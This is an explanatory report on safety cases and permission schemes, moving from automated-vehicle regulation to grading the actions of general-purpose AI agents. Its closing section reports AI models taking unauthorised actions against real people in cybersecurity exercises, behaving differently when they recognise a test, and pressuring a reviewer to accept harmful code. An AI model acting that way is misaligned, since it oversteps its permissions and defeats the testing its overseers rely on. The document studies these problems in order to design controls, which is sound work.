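1. **Scope.** Developers work out what the vehicle needs from the detector. In the example, it must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a sign that does not exist in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
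2. **Requirements for the model.** They translate these needs into measurements that suit machine learning. The model must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. It must keep that score in specified ranges of rain, fog, glare and other conditions.
3. **Data.** They check that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example uses German images for a British vehicle, so the developers remove signs that British roads don't have. They also add synthetic images because too few show heavy rain.
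4. **Training.** They record why they chose each model and training method, and test the candidates on data held back from training.
5. **Verification.** They test the chosen model on separate, deliberately difficult images. They may also prove mathematically that small changes to particular images will not alter the result.
6. **Deployment.** They repeat tests on the vehicle's own computer and plan how to monitor the assumptions in service.

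Each stage supplies a pattern for part of the argument, with blanks for the developers to fill in. A reviewer can then trace a figure such as 0.90 back to the danger of missing a stop sign. This partly replaces tracing requirements to code, as is done for conventional software.

At 30 frames a second, a 1% false detection rate could make the vehicle detect a non-existent stop sign about every three seconds. The vehicle would have to detect the sign in several frames before braking, and the same advertisement might fool the detector in all of them. The single score could also hide a weakness, so the developers must show that any model scoring 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements. The data requirement is also demanding, because the example calls for images of every viable combination of six conditions with three or four values each, up to 1,728 in all.

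AMLAS does not specify how much stronger the evidence should be when a failure could do more harm. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to define precise safety measures for machine learning or how to justify the data. They designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before entering service, not for generative models such as language models.

Other teams have applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, wildfire alerts and medical advice. While deploying a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, its developers found a hazard they had missed during design. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. They reopened the hazard analysis, which a safety case written once and never updated would not have required.

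### How Waymo decides it is ready

Waymo releases new driving software only if it judges that no unreasonable risk remains. It considers hazards from the vehicle's architecture, such as a steering computer failing; from its driving behaviour, such as pulling out too closely in front of a cyclist; and from operations in service, such as remote staff responding too slowly to a stranded car. Waymo sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and uses safety performance indicators to help judge whether a release meets them.

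One of Waymo's benchmarks is a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In simulations of real fatal crashes that Waymo published in 2022, its software avoided 75% of the collisions and the model avoided 62.5%. The model is a stricter benchmark than average drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted. But the simulations were based on crashes that human drivers had been in, so they could not reveal mistakes that only driverless cars make. Waymo's good crash record on the road provides some of the missing evidence, although it comes from earlier software releases.

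Waymo chooses its own criteria and decides when it has met them. An outside regulator has to judge whether those criteria protect the public and whether to let the cars operate.

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate treaty that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

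The safety case is central to the draft rules, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate and run an audited safety management system. They must also show that their simulations are credible, record safety data and report problems in service. Authorities may ask for demonstrations or more tests. The draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but sets no numerical performance limits.

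An automated driving system must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Developers have considerable freedom to decide what that means. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they should explain how they apply the comparison, and no approach is presumed to be better than another.

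The developer's choice of comparison driver can change whether a system is accepted. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops in about 24 metres, while one who takes 1.5 seconds needs about 35 metres. A system that hits the pedestrian could therefore be accepted if the developer compared it with the slower driver, but not if it compared it with the faster one.

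UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but under the treaty notice for Regulation 185, countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). It was therefore not in force at the start of December 2026. The other set of rules requires each country to act, and Sidley considered it almost certain that the United States would not copy the text into its own regulations.

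Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum received a guidance document for its November 2026 session that covers the structure of safety cases. In October, British officials identified requirements in Regulation 185 that had no matching provisions for assessment. Japan raised the concern that when one AI model performs the entire driving task, investigators may be unable to trace the cause of an accident. A safety case for such a system could not easily make separate claims about the detector and the planner.

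### European and British rules

The European Union combines prescribed tests with a safety argument. Its rules for fully automated vehicles include performance requirements and tests, but the European Commission considers these insufficient for such complex systems. Manufacturers must also supply documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its life.

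The EU also limited how many vehicles could benefit from exemptions in its early approvals. Under the small-series scheme, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law. The cap limits the total harm if an approval is mistaken. In 2026 the European Commission added technical requirements for automated valet parking, which drives an empty car slowly through a car park. Officials judged that the technology was ready for large-scale use and that such cars could now comply with the ordinary approval rules.

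Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company that seeks authorisation takes responsibility for how its vehicle drives. In 2025 the government planned to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027. For trials, BSI's *PAS 1881:2020* (2020) specifies what an operational safety case should contain. Such a case covers only the trial, including its route and staff, so it would not justify a permanent service.

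### American rules

The United States has no federal requirement for a driverless car to have a safety case. Instead, manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply with federal standards, which by law must be objective. Some of these standards assume that a person is driving. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes proposals to exempt vehicles without manual controls from the agency's rules on windscreen wipers and defrosting, because no one needs to see the road to drive them.

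Until the standards change, a manufacturer can ask for an exemption. NHTSA now attaches an operational authorisation that sets conditions for the system's current abilities, and it can change those conditions later. A company could begin with slow vehicles in one district, then request higher speeds or a larger area, so NHTSA can extend authority in stages. The agency can also respond when problems appear. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its contact with companies about reported crashes contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls, although these figures include driver-assistance systems.

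In March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving. These requirements would need objective tests. NHTSA is also replacing its 2017 guidance chapter by chapter, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment of Automated Driving*. One chapter may cover safety cases, but the guidance will be voluntary.

The SELF DRIVE Act, proposed in Congress, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the bill would also override state bans on driverless vehicles if the manufacturer had developed a safety case. A weak case should not be enough to override a ban. Preventing that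 would depend on whether a regulator had to find the case convincing or merely had to receive it.

A separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require safety cases for driverless lorries in interstate commerce. According to UL Standards & Engagement, the case would have to show that the lorry is at least as safe as one without automated driving. In August 2026 Congress was still debating safety standards and how far federal law should override state rules, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

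### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Prescribed requirements are easier to compare and audit than arguments. Two assessors can usually agree on whether a test achieved branch coverage, but they may disagree about whether 300 siren trials were realistic. Prescribed requirements work less well for new technology, as the rules on windscreen wipers show. A safety case can accommodate a new design, but the people who write it have an incentive to reach a favourable conclusion.

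Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them and overlook evidence that doesn't. She thought engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. A team that only wanted to support the shuttle's four claims might never have thought of the ambulance, because stopping looked like a success in every test.

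A safety case can miss the main dangers, as one did for the British military's Nimrod surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.

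The Nimrod safety case supports Leveson's warning, but it also broke basic rules of good practice, so it does not show that a competent safety case would have failed. Haddon-Cave's review called for shorter safety cases that operators would write and use themselves, not for abolishing them. It also suggested renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

Prescribed schemes do not prevent bias either. Car makers have an incentive to choose lower ASILs, and Boeing's favourable assumptions about pilots survived a detailed certification process. A safety case at least requires the company to write such assumptions down, where critics can challenge them.

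Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have tried to build that challenge into their method, Assurance 2.0. Developers and reviewers search for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. They record each one and then refute it, change the system or argument, or justify accepting the remaining doubt. The aim is a case examined so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. The ambulance objection is a defeater, and moving the shuttle's route largely answers it.

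This answers Leveson's criticism only if the search is serious. A team could record 50 easy defeaters, refute them all and miss the dangerous one. Reviewers with different experience would help, such as ambulance drivers reviewing the shuttle. Rewarding people for finding problems that delay a launch would also help.

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson noted that most publications offered opinions or explained how to write a case, without measuring the effect. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) found faulty reasoning in real safety arguments, which shows that reviewers need to check the logic as well as the evidence, but it did not compare safety cases with prescription. The published uses of AMLAS mainly show that teams can complete the process. A better test would hide several hazards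 in a design, give it to one group of reviewers with a safety case and to another with a prescribed checklist, and count the hazards each group found.

### Levels for parts and a case for the whole

Developers can combine fixed levels with a safety case. The shuttle's brake controller is conventional equipment, so the company can develop it to ASIL D under ISO 26262 and use the assessment as evidence for the claim that the shuttle can stop within 7 metres. It can use AMLAS for the detector and operating procedures for roadworks near the hospital. The company then has to show in the safety case that these parts together control the risk.

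*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* similarly uses the two standards to fill gaps that component standards leave in automated driving. UL 4600 provides the structure of claims and evidence, while ISO 5083 focuses on designing and testing the automated driving system. Braband and Schäbe likewise understood the draft of UL 4600 as extending IEC 61508, not replacing it.

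A safety case for the whole system can also catch problems that separate specialist teams miss. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US Department of Defense reuse its existing safety and security documents as evidence in one argument. It describes a robot whose mechanical parts pass a safety review while a separate team tests its software for ordinary security flaws. Neither group checks whether someone could make the robot move dangerously by manipulating its sensor data.

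The company must still check the assumptions behind each level it borrows. If the supplier had designed the shuttle's brake controller for ordinary cars, it might have chosen ASIL C because it expected most drivers to avoid a crash by using the parking brake. With no driver to do this, the shuttle would need ASIL D. Even a genuine certificate from the supplier would not support the company's claim unless the shuttle had another way to stop.

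## Setting permissions for general-purpose AI agents by severity and evidence

The hospital shuttle's safety case covers one route in stated conditions, but a general-purpose AI agent may have no fixed use or environment until someone gives it a task. Most such agents consist of a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a company's databases or a payment system, and the model chooses which to use and in what order. The same agent might summarise sales reports and later change a busy server's settings.

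### Grading the action instead of the model

An assurance level is assigned to a function, and a general-purpose agent has no single function. The harm it could do depends on the permissions its owner grants. If a company lets a model read a sales report, a mistake could produce a wrong summary. If the company also gives it access to the payroll account, a similar mistake could send everyone's wages to the wrong place. The model is the same in both cases, so a single level for the model would be wrong in at least one of them.

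Banks face this problem when they register agents in their model inventories, which record each model's inputs, outputs and validation status on a particular date. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) explains that an agent picks its tools as it works, may hand tasks to other agents, and can take different steps in response to identical prompts. Its provider may also replace the underlying model, so an agent that a bank validated yesterday may run on a different model today.

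*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that the word "agent" has no widely accepted definition. OpenAI emphasises that agents complete tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasises that its models direct their own processes and use of tools. A rule about agents would invite disputes over which products it covered, which a rule about deleting databases would avoid.

A better unit to grade is a permitted action in its setting, such as "restart one of the shop's web servers, at most five times a day". Analysts can judge in advance how much harm this action could do, as they can for a valve. A wrong restart does the same harm whichever model causes it, so changing the model requires new evidence but not a new hazard analysis. Ordinary access controls can enforce the limit by withholding the passwords a model would need to exceed it.

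Grading actions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that opens a firewall, widens an account's access, rolls back a service and exports its logs. A reviewer might reasonably approve each step, but together the steps could expose private data. Analysts therefore also have to grade the whole set of permissions by the worst combination of actions it allows, including anything the agent can get other agents to do.

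### Four proposals

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose certifying how far an agent acts without its user. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and asks the agent for help. The user is a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3 and an approver at level 4. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only watch the agent or switch it off.

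To get a certificate, a developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", which resembles a safety case but argues that the agent will behave at a given level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute, tests the agent and issues the certificate. The developer must renew it after any change to the model, tools or environment, although a minor change might need only a quick review.

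Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by giving it tasks without help, then adding help until it reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that needs less help gets a higher level. This could misclassify a reckless agent. An agent that never asked permission and often failed would need a lot of help to reach the success rate, so it would get a low level despite acting freely. The procedure also does not require anyone to judge how bad a failure would be.

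Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, do consider the consequences. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil and grade each system twice. Its capability runs from C1, for a model that returns a result when called, to C5, for a system that could run an entire operation. Its allowed autonomy has five levels:

- **A1:** A person does the work and calls the agent for individual tasks.
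- **A2:** The agent gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- **A3:** The agent acts under supervision, and people can approve, reverse or limit the effects of what it does.
- **A4:** The agent pursues a goal within fixed constraints, without approval for each step.
- **A5:** People set policies, and the agent makes and carries out the decisions.

A system's capability sets its maximum level, so a C4 system can have at most A4. Reviewers then look for a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the system.

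One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can do the whole job (C4) but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. Its capability is C3, but it may only advise (A2), partly because installing wrongly sized equipment in a well is irreversible. Zheng and colleagues show that a company can use the scheme, but they give no failure rates for either system. They also rely on the company's existing questionnaire to determine acceptable risk, so the scheme does not specify how much evidence would justify a higher level.

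He and Yu grade each action when an agent proposes it. The agent has no passwords of its own and can only submit a request. Software turns the request into a structured contract that names the target and the way to undo the change, then calculates a score:

Consequence = α × blast radius + β × added privilege + γ × data sensitivity + δ × irreversibility + η × uncertainty

Blast radius is how many resources and services the change could affect. The score, company policy and local rules together determine which of six levels applies. L0 covers diagnostic queries, and at L1 the agent drafts changes for a person to submit. Restarting a service that stores no data is L2 and needs an automatic policy check. Rolling back a deployment is L3 and also needs agreement among several automated reviewers. Exporting logs is L4 and needs human signatures as well. The agent may never take L5 actions, such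 as deleting audit logs. A separate program makes each approved change after checking that the situation is still the same.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 requests that three engineers had labelled, running the full set five times. The software chose the same route as the engineers in 96.8% of cases, reduced human approvals by 68.2%, and had an unsafe admission rate of 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that proposed 1,000 changes a day would make about four unsafe ones. The test ran on a single workstation with simulated changes, and repeating the same requests added little independent evidence.

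Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose controlling who can use AI systems by sorting the systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier use. An independent body would rate each system on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would set the tier. Anyone could use a Tier 1 system, but only vetted organisations could use a Tier 3 system. Their use would be recorded, and the provider could withdraw their access.

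Toh and Jain rely partly on studies in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training, in one case for under $200 of computing. These findings are a reason not to publish the most capable models, but they do not show that the tiers would reduce harm. The tiers also do not determine whether an agent may delete its user's database.

| Proposal | What goes in | What comes out | Supporting evidence |
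|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | A working agent, its tools and environment, and an autonomy case | A maximum autonomy level | Reasoning and imagined scenarios |
| Zheng and colleagues | A capability rating and a risk assessment, including reversibility | An allowed autonomy level for one deployment | Two systems in use, without failure rates |
| He and Yu | One proposed action, current system data and company policy | Approval, escalation or refusal | A prototype with simulated changes |
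| Toh and Jain | Capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety record | A tier of users who may have access | Reasoning and studies of removable safety training |

He and Yu come closest to grading actions in context, but the evidence they attach to a request mostly concerns the state of the servers rather than the agent's past reliability. None of the four proposals specifies how low a failure rate an agent must demonstrate before it receives more authority.

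### Adding up ratings

A rating from 1 to 4 often shows only order. A 4 is worse than a 3, but nobody has established by how much, and adding ratings makes sense only if those differences are known.

Suppose analysts rate two actions for severity and irreversibility, then add the ratings. The first action gets 4 and 1, for a total of 5, and the second gets 3 and 3, for a total of 6, so the second looks riskier. If the analysts relabelled the top severity class from 4 to 10, the order of the classes would stay the same, but the first action would score 11 and look riskier. The ranking therefore depends on the numbers chosen as labels.

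Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula for banks shows how this can affect a decision:

Risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact scores range from 1 to 10 and autonomy scores from 1 to 5. Each tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5 to the tool score, and each tool with irreversible effects adds 5. The total tool score is capped at 20. Ten tools that read reports therefore add as much to the score as one that wires money. In the sample inventory, a document indexer with 60 read-only tools has a tool score of 20, while an agent that executes trades has a tool score of 13.

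The cap does keep the indexer in the lowest tier, as Narayanan and Nagaraj intended. But consider an agent that can write directly to a trading system (impact 10), has one irreversible tool, and acts unless a person intervenes in time (autonomy 2):

0.6 × (10 × 2) + 0.4 × 5 = 14

The middle tier starts at 15.2, so this agent also falls in the lowest tier, where validators need to check only the distribution of its outputs.

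Adding class numbers makes more sense in the ISO 26262 procedure because some of its classes, such as controllability classes C1 and C2, differ by about a factor of ten. Adding ratings spaced this way is roughly like multiplying probabilities.

He and Yu limit the problem by having security engineers tune the weights against past incidents and expert judgements. Company policy can also forbid an action whatever its score. The score is best understood as a prediction of what experts would decide, supported by the 96.8% agreement, rather than a measurement of risk.

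Toh and Jain use the highest rating instead of adding the ratings together, so three mild ratings cannot offset a severe one. The drawback is that a system with one high rating gets the same tier as a system with four, though this is usually the safer error when setting permissions.

### Capability thresholds at frontier developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models, each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls.

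Anthropic's original 2023 scheme looked much like a set of assurance levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it matched levels of capability with required safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Under a later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if it was far enough below the next threshold, or if it had passed that threshold and had the ASL-3 safeguards.

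Anthropic changed this approach in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps capability thresholds but no longer builds its recommendations around ASLs. It now recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a strong argument that the model will not cause the harm in question. Anthropic still promises at least its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but does not commit to following all its industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe.

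The revision resembles the move from prescribed levels to safety cases, and it has the same weakness that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment. Anthropic acknowledges this and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments. It says that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request external reviews of the company's risk reports since April 2026.

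These thresholds mostly concern the harm a model could do if people misused it or it had the wrong goals. One is whether it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The thresholds work like severity ratings, so crossing one calls for stronger safeguards. They do not show whether a model is reliable enough for a particular job. A weak model could delete the wrong database without crossing any of them, and a model that crosses several could still be excellent at restarting servers.

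Another of Anthropic's thresholds is closer to a permission scheme because it depends on authority as well as capability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The supporting argument may include monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence that the model is unable or not inclined to sabotage its users' work.

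Feng and colleagues criticise frameworks that test only whether a model can complete a dangerous task by itself. An agent that fails alone but succeeds once a user clicks "approve" is almost as risky as one that needs no approval.

### An agent in IT operations

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to look after its servers. The shop can rate the severity of possible losses using the US military standard's financial limits, which run from negligible (under $100,000) to catastrophic ($10 million or more).

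The agent first needs to read the servers' logs. Reading cannot change anything, but the logs contain customers' addresses, and a leak could cost $2 million. The shop therefore removes personal data from the logs and blocks the agent from sending anything outside the company. The worst remaining result is a wrong diagnosis. The filter and the block are conventional software, so the shop can test them thoroughly and needs little evidence about the model.

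A wrong restart costs $500 in lost sales, and the service returns within a minute. The damage would grow if the agent kept restarting every server, so a separate program limits it to one restart at a time and five a day. If all five were wrong, the day's loss would be $2,500.

The agent normally needs to restart a server three times a day, or about 90 times a month, and the shop will tolerate one wrong restart a month. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1 in 90, the shop needs about 270 independent, realistic trials without an error. The agent can complete these trials in three months by proposing restarts that staff check and carry out.

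Deleting the order database would cost the shop $20 million. Staff delete about ten obsolete databases a year, and the shop will accept one wrongful deletion in 1,000 years, or 1 error in 10,000 deletions. Showing that the agent meets this limit would take about 30,000 error-free trials, equivalent to 3,000 years of real deletions. If a person approved each deletion and caught nine errors in ten, the most that process engineers usually assume, the shop would still need 3,000 error-free trials. It should refuse the agent permission to delete databases and let it only draft deletion requests.

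The shop could instead let the agent disconnect a database that seemed obsolete. This would be safer because the data would stay intact for 30 days, and staff could reconnect the database within minutes if someone needed it. A mistake might cost $5,000. If the shop accepted one wrong disconnection a year, about 30 correct proposals would be enough evidence to allow this. Staff would still make the final deletion, and the shop would have to prevent the agent from accessing the backups.

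| Action | Worst loss within the limits | Reversible | Evidence needed | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read filtered logs | Negligible | Nothing to reverse | Tests of the filter and network block | Unsupervised |
| Restart one server, up to five times a day | $2,500 a day, negligible | Yes | Tests of the limit, 270 correct proposals | Unsupervised after the trial |
| Disconnect one database for 30 days | $5,000, negligible | Yes | Tests of reconnection, 30 correct proposals | With approval until the trial ends |
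| Delete a database | $20 million, catastrophic | No | 30,000 correct trials | Draft requests only |

He and Yu reach similar permissions, and would also forbid an agent to delete databases.

If the provider replaces the model, the 270 proposals no longer count as evidence, and the agent should return to proposing restarts. Narayanan and Nagaraj would similarly suspend an agent after a model change until it passed its tests again. The filter, the network block and the limit on restarts do not depend on the model, so the evidence for them remains valid.

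### Models that behave differently under test

The 270 trials are useful only if the agent behaves the same way afterwards. A steel spring breaks at the same rate whether or not technicians are testing it, but a language model may recognise a test and act differently. Some harmful actions also occur because a model chooses to go beyond its instructions, not because it makes an error in carrying them out.

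In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running cybersecurity exercises with internet access. AISI (2026) reported that models took unauthorised actions against real people who had no part in the exercises, although no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's safeguards for generally released models were off.

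Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other developers' models.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. The cause matters because only improved training would make the models safer outside a test. Newer models do not always behave better, though. AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than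 earlier OpenAI models.

Statistical evidence can be worthless if an agent can tell when it is being tested. Suppose an agent misuses its permissions in 1 of every 100 tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, it will pass 10,000 of them and still misuse its permissions in real use. If it recognises 90%, only the other 1,000 tests are informative, and clean results on those would give an upper bound on the misuse rate of 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. Testers usually do not know what percentage the agent recognises, so they cannot correct the bound.

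Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real. This stops developers from dismissing failures, but it does not make a clean result more convincing.

Developers can also argue that a model is not deceptive enough to invalidate the tests. Anthropic argued this about Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, although it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. These results give some reason for confidence, but they also come from tests, and Anthropic warns in its own policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

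Controls outside the model are a more dependable way to limit harm. AISI concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

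The online shop's limits work the same way. The $2,500 daily figure is based on the agent using every restart as badly as it can, so it holds even if the agent behaved well only during the trial. The shop relies on the 270 proposals to avoid inconvenience and on the separate program to prevent serious loss. No comparable limit exists for deleting the order database, which is another reason to refuse that permission.

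Evidence from real work partly avoids the problem because there may be no test for the agent to recognise. However, an agent could behave differently once it had more authority, so three months of sensible restarts would be weak evidence about how it would handle deletions.

External limits are also much harder to design when a program cannot distinguish harmful actions from useful ones. If the shop's agent wrote code, a dangerous change might look like a routine repair, so a person would need to review it. In AISI's most serious case, however, the model tried to pressure a person into accepting harmful code. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent might gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions.

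The assumption that a person catches nine errors in ten comes from operators responding to alarms. Unlike an alarm, an agent's explanation can persuade a reviewer to accept faulty code, so the shop should assume a lower catch rate if its reviewer relies on that explanation. The shop could instead have someone examine and test the code without seeing what the agent wrote about it.
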